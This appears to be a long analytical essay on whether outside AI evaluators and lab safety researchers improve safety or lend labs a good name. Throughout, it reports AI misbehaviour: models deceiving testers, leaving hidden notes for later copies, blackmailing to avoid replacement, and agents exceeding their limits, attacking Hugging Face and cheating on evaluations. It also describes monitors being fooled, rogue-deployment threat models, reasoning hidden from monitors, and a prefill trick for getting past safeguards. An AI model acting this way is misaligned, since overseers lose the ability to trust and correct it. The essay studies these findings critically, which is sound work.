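Using interpretability in training carries a risk that using it for inspection doesn't. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may become more honest, or it may learn to make things up in a way the probe can't detect. Segerie quotes Yudkowsky's warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Developers can reduce the risk by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, and by keeping other probes out of training so they remain useful as independent checks. A company that sells both training tools and monitoring tools needs to be clear about which probes it has used for which purpose.

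Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI involves both, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work and is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

Goodfire also has financial ties to both leading labs. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, relays an account in The Information that a senior OpenAI manager had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. The talks took place during the summer, when OpenAI was investigating security incidents involving its models and hoped Goodfire's technology would explain them. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. In 2025, Anthropic had made its first direct investment in another start-up by contributing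 $1 million to Goodfire's $50 million funding round. Amodei's public endorsement was probably worth more than the money.

The work is still useful, because a lab that finds a problem during training can fix it before anyone uses the model, and the engineers who run the training most need to know about it. But OpenAI lists Goodfire among its independent assessors, alongside METR and Apollo, and a reader could easily assume that all of them are there to judge the company. An accurate label, such as "contractor", would remove most of the safety-washing problem without changing what Goodfire does.

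Goodfire's publications from the project will show how much the project can also inform the public. A paper on problems that Goodfire's researchers had repaired would be good science and a good advertisement for both companies. If Goodfire also reported the problems that OpenAI's monitors had missed, and any that OpenAI chose not to fix, outsiders would learn something about the safety of the models as well as the quality of the tools.

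## Safety researchers employed by the labs

A lab's own safety researchers don't claim to be independent, so readers are less likely to mistake them for outside judges than to mistake Goodfire for one. Critics make a more personal charge against them. They say that the researchers' presence helps a lab recruit and look responsible, that pay, shares and friendships gradually change their judgement, and that they have little say over what the lab releases. If all of this is true, someone who joins a lab to make AI safer improves the lab's reputation but achieves little for anyone else.

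Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes the bluntest charge, that people who hope to change a lab's plans from within are deluding themselves. She wrote this in a farewell to the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She admitted there that she had been a hypocrite, because she had been trying to change that movement from within. In comments under another of her posts, she argued that the industry quickly captures would-be reformers at the labs, who then rationalise together.

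Joe Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, makes a calmer case in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025). When software engineers ask him whether they should join a frontier lab, he always says no. He worries that most of the safety work labs do "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever more powerful models, and doesn't address the hardest problems. He doesn't expect a lab to force its safety researchers to build more capable models.

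### Lending a lab a good name

Anthropic's early history gives the recruitment claim some support. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, when a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to found the company, leading figures in AI safety recommended that engineers apply, and wealthy allies invested. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs there after Anthropic turned to commercial products.

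Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, complained privately to 80,000 Hours about its job board, which listed IT support and general software engineering jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic alongside safety research posts. 80,000 Hours told readers that it had "handpicked" the listings to help them tackle the world's most pressing problems. It removed one of the jobs he had flagged. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is more cautious than the board was. It warns that some lab roles might be extremely harmful and advises people to be willing to leave.

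In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen writes that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. He wants people in AI safety to stop endorsing safety research at the labs, so that the public can see they don't condone it. None of this evidence shows how many engineers chose a lab because respected safety researchers already worked there. Asking new recruits would be a simple way to find out.

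Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore called a sellout, has given the fullest reply. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and is known for his writing on whether AIs might seek power. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) conceded that his choice sent a signal, since he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some of its competitors'. He wrote the essay partly to show the extent of his endorsement.

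Carlsmith put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try with current knowledge. His statement is unlikely to reassure anyone who reads it about superintelligence, but far more people will hear that a respected philosopher joined Anthropic than will read several thousand words about his doubts. Anthropic may even gain from those doubts, because hiring someone who voices them makes the company look open to criticism.

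### Who would otherwise take the job

How much a hire matters depends partly on replaceability, or how easily the lab could have found somebody similar. Suppose a lab has one vacancy for a safety researcher. The best applicant would do work worth 10 points a year, on some agreed scale, and the runner-up 9. By hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up, the lab gains only 1 point of research a year. It also gains almost no extra legitimacy, because the public has heard of neither applicant.

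Now suppose a famous researcher applies, whose work would be worth 14 points, 5 more than the runner-up's. The lab would also gain a name that investors and journalists recognise. So the hires who could do the most for safety may also do the most for the lab's image. Carlsmith is much closer to this case than a new graduate would be.

The runner-up doesn't disappear, and the person who takes the job gives up other work. The effect on safety research as a whole is therefore

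(hire's work at the lab − runner-up's work at the lab) + (runner-up's work elsewhere − hire's work elsewhere)

If the ordinary hire would have done 9 points of work at a nonprofit, and the runner-up swaps places with them and does 8 there, the net gain is (10 − 9) + (8 − 9) = 0.

Both sides can misuse this reasoning. A researcher who excuses the harm by saying "if I don't take the job, someone else will" can't also count all 10 points as a benefit. Critics who blame an ordinary hire for making the lab respectable have to explain why the runner-up wouldn't have done the same. Rogero points out that the researcher's excuse also assumes that the new hire improves safety more than a typical engineer would, without being any better at making models more capable.

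If the lab would otherwise have left the job empty, the hire adds the full 10 points to the lab's research, though some other employer still loses a researcher. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* argues that AI safety is short of talent and that many of the labs' research projects still don't have enough people.

When asked whether he would prefer the labs to have no safety staff, Ellen said it depended on the work. He would welcome employees who narrowed the range of uses a lab's models were built for. But if a job was close to ceremonial, because safety research couldn't keep up with the growth of the models, he would rather the lab left it unfilled and admitted its recklessness.

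Carlsmith was unsure whether he should work at Anthropic, mainly because he might have done more good elsewhere. He also took seriously the complaint that the company already employs too many of the field's safety researchers, which could lead them to think alike or make them reluctant to criticise it. He decided to "bite the bullet" and join them anyway, because he thought his particular job was better done there.

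### What researchers get from being inside

Lab staff can study models that the public hasn't seen, and can spend the lab's money on contractors and data. *Reasons for and against* adds that working with a model well ahead of public ones may speed up the rest of a researcher's work. These advantages matter more as the work moves out of universities. Transformer reports that research on making models safe is increasingly done by AI companies and by nonprofits that have more money than universities and move faster.

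Rogero grants that labs have produced landmark safety research, and he is glad of it. But he expects a lab to use any safety result that can also improve its products. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop this method, and it made chatbots much easier to sell. He also warns that an employee who makes an important discovery may be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company.

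He works at MIRI and tells everyone to stay away from the labs, but he suggests that people with the right skills consider METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, among others. These include the evaluators that Alfour accuses of providing cover. He objects mainly to joining an organisation that is trying to build superhuman AI.

Mixed purposes also cause disputes over individual projects. In an online argument about a research fellowship at Anthropic, one participant accepted that about a sixth of the projects had turned out not to be mainly about safety, and that another sixth could serve both safety and capabilities. This participant thought that was a good ratio because research often changes direction. Another replied that a programme advertised as AI safety should at least warn applicants of this, since they might otherwise face an awkward choice about whether to refuse a project.

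Not all safety research from the labs is reassuring. Evan Hubinger, who previously worked at MIRI and OpenAI, heads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose duties include finding mistakes in the company's approach to safety. He defended the experiment in which Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail. Critics thought it made the models look too dangerous, and one of them wrote new versions of the scenario. When one version left out an instruction to think about "your ability to continue pursuing your goals", signs of self-preservation disappeared from all ten of the model's responses. This is a fair criticism of the experiment's design, but it implies that the researchers overstated the danger, not that they covered it up.

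### Pay, shares and friends

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000 a year. Much of the pay at such companies comes as equity. Another commenter asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity, arguing that someone who assesses whether Claude's design is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the honest answer is that training should stop.

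Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. Dropping out of the race could cost equity holders a great deal of money, which might bias their judgement or make their interests differ from everybody else's. But he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for freedom, security and his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and to reconsider if his influence grew. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value.

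Another Anthropic employee said equity hardly affected their decisions, since they couldn't remember ever thinking about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, and said pressures such as their social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were stronger.

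Giving the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict. According to an employee in the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that its relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their shares. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of theirs. An early employee with equity worth $10 million could give away $5 million, and charities would receive $20 million. If Anthropic's value fell by half, the employee would lose $2.5 million of the remaining $5 million, and the charities would lose $10 million. A generous person might find the charities' loss harder to accept.

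Carlsmith also considered having labs pay safety staff the same total amount entirely in cash. If safety researchers instead refused their equity, as some critics would like, they would take a large pay cut, and those who care about both safety and money might choose to work on capabilities. Cash wouldn't remove every pressure, because an employee may also fear losing a salary, but the people who judge a model's safety wouldn't become richer when the company sold more of it.

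The influence of friends and colleagues is harder to remove than a financial stake. One of Carlsmith's readers recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably harms a person's judgement more than owning shares does. The reader concluded that lab employees should refuse the shares and also have an explicit plan for resisting their colleagues' influence. Carlsmith had part of such a plan. He had published his main views before joining Anthropic and meant to stay in touch with people who disagreed with it. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something that justified the change.

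The argument about the fellowship shows how hard such bias is to prove. One critic compared lab safety researchers to scientists studying "cigarette safety" at a tobacco company, who probably found a way to see their work as honest. A defender replied that tobacco scientists hadn't usually spent years warning about cigarettes before taking the job, and that if the lab researchers' work was bad, the simpler explanation was that they were mistaken. The defender also argued that if the deception were deliberate, some true believers would have quit and exposed it. The critic answered that nobody was alleging deliberate deception, and that silence proves little when people have signed agreements not to criticise their former employer.

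A better test is whether insiders support things that would hurt their employer, and Hubinger's record on this is mixed. In *evhub's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts and the replies to them, he defended Anthropic's partnership with the defence contractor Palantir, which lets US intelligence analysts use Claude. He said he had shown the post to Anthropic first but that the views were his own. A frequent critic of Anthropic agreed that the basic arrangement seemed fine.

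Hubinger has also proposed a law that would force labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research. He argued that the rule would be enforceable because so many employees know how a lab uses its computers and could report cheating. One reader suggested 60% for serving customers, 15% for the lab's own safety research, 10% for outside safety research and 15% for anything else, including new models. The reader guessed that this split might halve the pace of progress, which would be expensive for Anthropic.

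Another participant asked why Hubinger wasn't advocating a global halt. This critic said that Anthropic justifies its work by presuming that a halt is infeasible, and that they had never seen anyone defend the presumption properly. Readers can't tell from the proposal alone whether a limit that slows Anthropic but lets it continue comes from a sincere pragmatist or from someone whose employer has narrowed what seems realistic.

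### Whether safety staff change decisions

Carlsmith thinks labs are well placed to share evidence of danger, set good examples for the industry and support regulation, and that safety staff can help them do so. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things at great cost to its business. Rogero thinks safety-minded people have already tried to steer the labs and lost to commercial incentives. Even so, he wrote in an online comment that he had moved somewhat towards favouring having at least a few competent, safety-conscious people at the major labs, so that the safety movement could still learn some of what was happening there if the labs became more secretive. He still doubted the value of one more researcher at Anthropic.

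In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, which looks like strong evidence for the critics. The company weakened the promise even though it employed many people who had joined because of its caution. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Less than four months earlier, Carlsmith had written that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

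However, not all safety staff wanted the old pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop such commitments before he joined Anthropic, had explained his thinking in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's essay. Speaking only for himself, he said that he would stop if a very dangerous model showed clear signs of malice. In a doubtful case, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments and other labs to act, or whether they might laugh at Anthropic and carry on. This is close to the logic of the new policy. It isn't clear from the interview how much Karnofsky or his colleagues shaped the revision, but it suggests that there may have been safety staff on both the winning and losing sides of the argument.

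OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the critics' claim that safety staff can't affect release dates. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. We can reasonably infer that people working on safety designed or ran those tests, and that the results persuaded managers to wait.

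How much credit the safety researchers deserve is less clear. OpenAI was already under great pressure after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Even without the safety researchers, ordinary engineers might have found the problem and lawyers might have insisted on the delay. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers within days of the report, so a lab can act on a safety finding and still be a risky place for safety researchers to work.

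In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees signed a letter. A lab can't easily replace hundreds of engineers, so a letter with this many signatures could influence a lab more than a memo from one safety researcher. But the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories worked on safety, or who organised the letter. The timing is also weak evidence of the letter's influence. Amodei called for slower development two months later and Altman agreed with him, but the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month as the letter and could explain much of the change.

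Signatures are an imperfect guide to employees' views. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an earlier public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it was safe. Carlsmith hadn't signed when a reader asked him about it. He supported the right kind of ban but wanted to think more about what sort of public support to require.

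Some employees have given up on influencing the labs from within and resigned. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of putting money first. David Robinson, who had led work on the GPT-6 Astra system card, left OpenAI the following month. He evidently had some influence over what OpenAI told the public about the model, but OpenAI still released it in September and later shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

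A resignation shows that someone had lost confidence in the company, or in their own ability to change it. They may still have achieved something before they left, and their resignation can itself persuade colleagues or lawmakers. The labs can weaken that effect, though, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they used an engineer's resignation to advertise their safety efforts.

Smaller decisions get less attention, and safety staff may have more influence over them. An OpenAI employee told Hubinger that OpenAI doesn't let outside developers write the opening words of a model's answer because attackers can use this to get past safeguards, even though customers like the feature. The employee suggested that Anthropic do the same. Someone from Anthropic replied that its newer safeguards could withstand the trick. Neither said who made these decisions, but the exchange suggests that a lab will sometimes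 give up a popular feature for safety.

*Sleeper Agents*, one of the best-known experiments by Hubinger's team, trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A commenter praised this work but doubted that the team would ever challenge the beliefs underlying Anthropic's strategy. In the commenter's view, Anthropic acts as though there is perhaps a 3% chance that its models are scheming. The commenter argued that evidence seriously challenging this assumption could force the company to change direction, whereas *Sleeper Agents* mostly supported research it already wanted to do.

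### Naming and shaming

Elmore thinks people should face social consequences for joining a lab. She told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She has said she won't be friends with anyone who works for an AI lab, or go to parties where she has to be nice to them. She argues that many people in AI safety believe the labs could kill everyone, yet they stay on good terms with lab employees, which makes the job look respectable. Someone who would lose friends by joining might think harder before accepting.

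Harsh criticism like Elmore's can sway bystanders. One journalist felt that Carlsmith's anguished essay deserved some understanding, but wondered after reading Elmore's one-word verdict whether that was too forgiving. An effective altruist who agreed with Elmore thought her harsh tone attracted people tired of the movement's politeness towards powerful organisations.

It also drives allies away. One reader of her farewell had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and objected that she was now writing off people like him. In another argument with the movement, she accused a critic of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who knew him pointed out that he had worked on a project supporting grassroots lobbying of Congress, which is what PauseAI US does.

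A more serious objection is that shaming discourages candour. Carlsmith's essay gave his critics a long list of reasons to doubt his decision, and Elmore dismissed it as "grade A cope". A colleague who had the same doubts but said nothing would have been much harder to attack. Under one of Hubinger's posts, a commenter who believes the labs risk human extinction still said it was good for their staff to discuss criticism in public, and worried that demanding too much of them would discourage them from doing so.

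The same problem affects whistleblowing, because a frightened employee needs to know and trust someone outside the lab. Elmore has tried to address this by inviting lab employees to contact her if they want to share damaging information or need help leaving. Ellen has made a similar offer and given advice, such as seeing an experienced lawyer first. It is unclear whether employees would turn to someone who has publicly called their work evil. Rogero also doubts that whistleblowers are a dependable safeguard. He expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff and to keep it from known whistleblowers.

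Shame also works best on people who care what the critics think. An engineer who finds the risk of extinction absurd won't mind losing Elmore's friendship, but a safety researcher might. If the campaign succeeds, the labs could end up with as many employees as before, but fewer who worry about extinction. Ellen would accept that result, since he thinks worried, respectable employees make the labs look better than they are. But people who want someone inside the labs to object to a dangerous release have good reason to fear that outcome.

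Critics can hold employees to what they have said. Carlsmith negotiated the right to write freely about AI, though Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his work there. He said that if he couldn't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. Anyone can check what he has published since and ask him about it.

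## What outside access has revealed and changed

The evaluators' main defence is that access is worth its price. A tester who works with a lab can find things that nobody outside could otherwise know, and the lab may then act on them. Whether that happens is best judged case by case. An outside finding can have four results, roughly in order of how much they ask of the lab:

1. The evaluator learns something it couldn't have learned without access.
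2. The public learns it too.
3. The lab fixes the problem or corrects a mistaken claim.
4. The lab delays, restricts or cancels a release.

These steps follow in order, although a lab can skip disclosure by fixing a flaw without making it public. An evaluator deserves credit for a fix or a delay only if the lab acted because of the outside finding. A lab that restricts a model after an outside test may have planned to do so anyway.

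### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic paid Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved before training was finished, and printed Apollo's summary in the model's system card. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The snapshot also tried to write self-spreading programs, invent legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

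The advice quickly reached a wider audience through Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which made clear that the advice concerned an early version of the model.

Anthropic replied that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions, and most of Apollo's tests told it to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", made the real level of risk uncertain, but it still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It trained the model further, partly with a dataset it had left out by accident, and said this largely solved the problem of obeying harmful instructions.

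Apollo therefore told the public more than it told Anthropic. The fix is real if Anthropic's account is right, but Anthropic might well have made it without Apollo. Anthropic believed, from similar tests of its own, that the final model behaved about as well as others already on the market, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that model. Rerunning them would have been an obvious way to check.

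Apollo warned about an early snapshot, and Anthropic released a later version instead. But early snapshots aren't usually meant for release, and Anthropic didn't say that Apollo's advice had changed its plans, so it would be a stretch to say that Apollo blocked a release.

### A mistake in Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides better evidence of an evaluator's influence. Anthropic had argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself off the company's servers. One of its three main arguments was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

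That argument depends on how Anthropic trained the model. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. But if training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. METR asked Anthropic whether training had put such pressure on the written reasoning, and Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that it might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later explained publicly how it had dealt with such pressures in several models.

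This example strongly supports the evaluators, because Anthropic had apparently not noticed its mistake and no outsider could have found it by prompting the finished model. METR also got Anthropic to disclose more about how Opus 4 compared with earlier models. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with the report. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new.

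The review also had limits. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't verify some of Anthropic's figures on computing power. A company that wanted to deceive METR could probably have done so. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 might be able to act on bad aims almost by instinct, without revealing them in its reasoning. Anthropic had already released both models, so the review couldn't have delayed them.

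METR's later reviews of Anthropic's reports followed a similar course. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's section on automated research and again expected the public version to change. Evaluators have clearly influenced what Anthropic says about its models, but it is less clear how much these reviews have changed the models.

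### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised its evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent. METR based these findings on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems.

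METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, either to finish the task or to look as if they had. It drew on incidents the companies had reported to it privately, public reports and its own tests. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power.

The most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read that reasoning were likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied.

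METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected agents to get considerably better at this in the coming months.

Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack fits METR's finding about deception and overreach on hard tasks, though it differed somewhat from the scenario METR had described because OpenAI's staff had launched the agents to take a test. The public had therefore received a fairly accurate warning. The summary includes no example of a lab delaying a release or changing its practices because of the report, but METR designed the assessment to cover whole companies at regular intervals, not to decide on particular releases.

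### Testing the labs' monitors

Outsiders have also tested the systems that labs use to monitor their own agents. After an Anthropic employee approached METR, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and it concluded that current models would find this sort of sabotage very hard. An accurate summary of the test would include both the monitors' flaws and METR's conclusion, because either one alone would give a misleading picture of the danger.

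In the summer trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's production safeguards, which OpenAI said it had repaired. This is the clearest case of a practical fix. Outsiders needed access to internal code and documents to find the weaknesses, and better monitors protect against mistakes by every model they cover. But the only public evidence that the fixes work is OpenAI's own statement.

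In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors. It has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models, in collaborations it calls voluntary.

### The UK institute's tests of Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test it. Its findings came out six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The institute found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

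Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when the institute published, so the publication can't have caused the restriction. It was still useful because few outsiders could have checked Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, and it gave governments and security teams a better reason than Anthropic's word to take that claim seriously.

The institute's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how a lab can disclose a finding but leave it out of the publicity. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra's release, the institute published a new evaluation of the model in simulated supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in shared software to reach its other users. Astra carried out these attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that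 a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket points out that the launch announcement omitted independent findings that undercut this picture, including simulated attacks and fake identities, though OpenAI did describe them in the system card.

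Both sets of results could be accurate, since Astra may respect the limits of the tasks in OpenAI's test and still break the rules more often in the institute's simulations. But a customer who read only the announcement would trust Astra too much, as critics who allege safety-washing would expect. The system card and the institute's publication made the omission easy to detect, so outside testing also gave critics the evidence to correct the announcement.

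### Whether an evaluation has ever stopped a release

In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour writes that as far as he is aware, "no company was ever forced in any way as the result of external Evaluations." He also believes no model was ever blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment.

The criticism that evaluators can't force labs to act holds up in every case above, because each lab invited the evaluators and decided for itself what to do with the results. The table shows the most that public evidence supports.

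| Case | Highest rung supported | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo and the early Opus 4 snapshot | Publication; Anthropic also made a fix, but had largely seen the problem itself | Anthropic |
| METR and the 2025 sabotage report | Correction of a mistaken claim | METR |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Publication | METR |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Fixes, which outsiders have not verified | OpenAI |
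| UK institute and Mythos Preview | Publication, after Anthropic had restricted the model | The Star |
| UK institute and GPT-6 Astra | Publication | UK AISI |

The part about constraints is too broad if it covers voluntary decisions by the labs. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, starting with a group of testers. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. These decisions show that worrying evidence can affect a release, but both companies presented them as their own, and no one has shown that an outside finding was decisive.

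Alfour is therefore probably right that no outside evaluation is publicly known to have stopped a release, but the evidence is incomplete. An evaluator could have privately persuaded a lab to postpone a model and be unable to say so. The lab might publicise such a delay to look responsible, or keep it quiet so that customers don't learn how bad the earlier version was. Labs could settle the matter by saying in each system card which outside findings changed the model, its safeguards or its release date.

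His standard also leaves out most of what evaluators have achieved. A lab that fixes its monitors before the next model arrives is safer, even if it releases that model on schedule. But if that model could kill many people, a somewhat better monitor would be a poor substitute for the power to block its release.

### How the public learned about the failures

The most serious known failures of 2026 came to light mostly without evaluators. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in because it was monitoring its own systems, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July without needing anyone's permission. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

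ITPro says that the news about Hugging Face prompted a series of admissions about similar behaviour, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that no evaluator could demand, though court cases are slow. Without Reuters' unnamed sources, outsiders might not have known that the labs were seeking editorial control over their assessors' reports.

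Each of these routes provides limited information. A victim can see that somebody broke in but usually can't tell what the attacking model was trying to do. A government can report what happened to its own website but not how often similar agents misbehaved elsewhere. None of these routes is likely to reveal a failure that stays inside a lab, such as a monitor that doesn't work.

METR and Redwood's investigation explained how the Hugging Face agents had communicated and what seemed to motivate them. In June, METR had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a different, internal model, but anyone who had read that report would have been less surprised by the attack in July.

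This comparison weakens the argument that the public needs voluntary evaluations to learn about disasters, but strengthens the argument that evaluations help people understand disasters and sometimes reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Laws requiring labs to report incidents would help the public learn about disasters and would probably make the evaluators' explanations more useful.

### Whether the tests are reliable

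An evaluator can also mislead people by mistake. In July 2025 the UK institute criticised "scheming evaluations", the kind of deception test that Apollo develops. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaint that many of these studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, and reach exaggerated conclusions. The institute compared the studies to 1970s research on apes and sign language, in which excited researchers read too much into a few striking episodes.

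The best-known example is the scenario in which Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic reported in its system card that the model tried blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. But the researchers had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It usually preferred to plead with the people in charge.

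A figure like 84% can't be read as the risk in ordinary use. The chance that a conversation ends in blackmail is

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation) × P(blackmail, given such a situation)

The experiment estimates only how often the model resorts to blackmail once it is in a position like this. If one conversation in 10 million put it there (a number chosen only for illustration), blackmail would occur about once in every 12 million conversations. This assumes the model would behave in a real situation as it did in an artificial one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the danger is serious or very rare.

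Researchers defended their work. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of Anthropic's blackmail study, said they had deliberately made the demonstration as shocking as possible to teach people about the risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said they had always been clear that the result came from a stress test and didn't represent normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood felt that people were unfairly lumping his work in with weaker studies, and the institute had praised the control condition in one of his papers. The institute also said that many studies in the field were good, and that it wanted better methods because it took the danger seriously.

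Others still used the critique for their own purposes. David Sacks, then at the White House, said it showed that the tests used a flawed method designed to grab headlines. A badly designed evaluation can frighten people more than the evidence justifies, and when somebody exposes its faults, opponents of regulation can use them to dismiss better work. It would also be vulnerable in court. Apollo itself wrote in 2024 that trustworthy tests matter most when a decision not to deploy a model could cost a company a lot of money, because the company might challenge the decision.

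The problem extends beyond scheming. Oxford researcher Harry Mayne and colleagues, including some at the institute, reviewed 445 AI evaluations. They found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring, scored it poorly and claimed more than their evidence supported.

Evaluators have since changed some of their methods. The institute now tries to state its hypotheses before running an experiment, and to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. In its 2026 assessment of the four companies, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and relied more on incidents from real work. Such evidence is harder to dismiss, but evaluators depend on the companies to share most of it.

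New models keep creating other problems. In July 2026, the UK institute found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The institute has also found that standard limits on computing power can make a model look less capable than it is. An evaluator who corrects only one of these errors could make the result less accurate.

### Tests that reached real people

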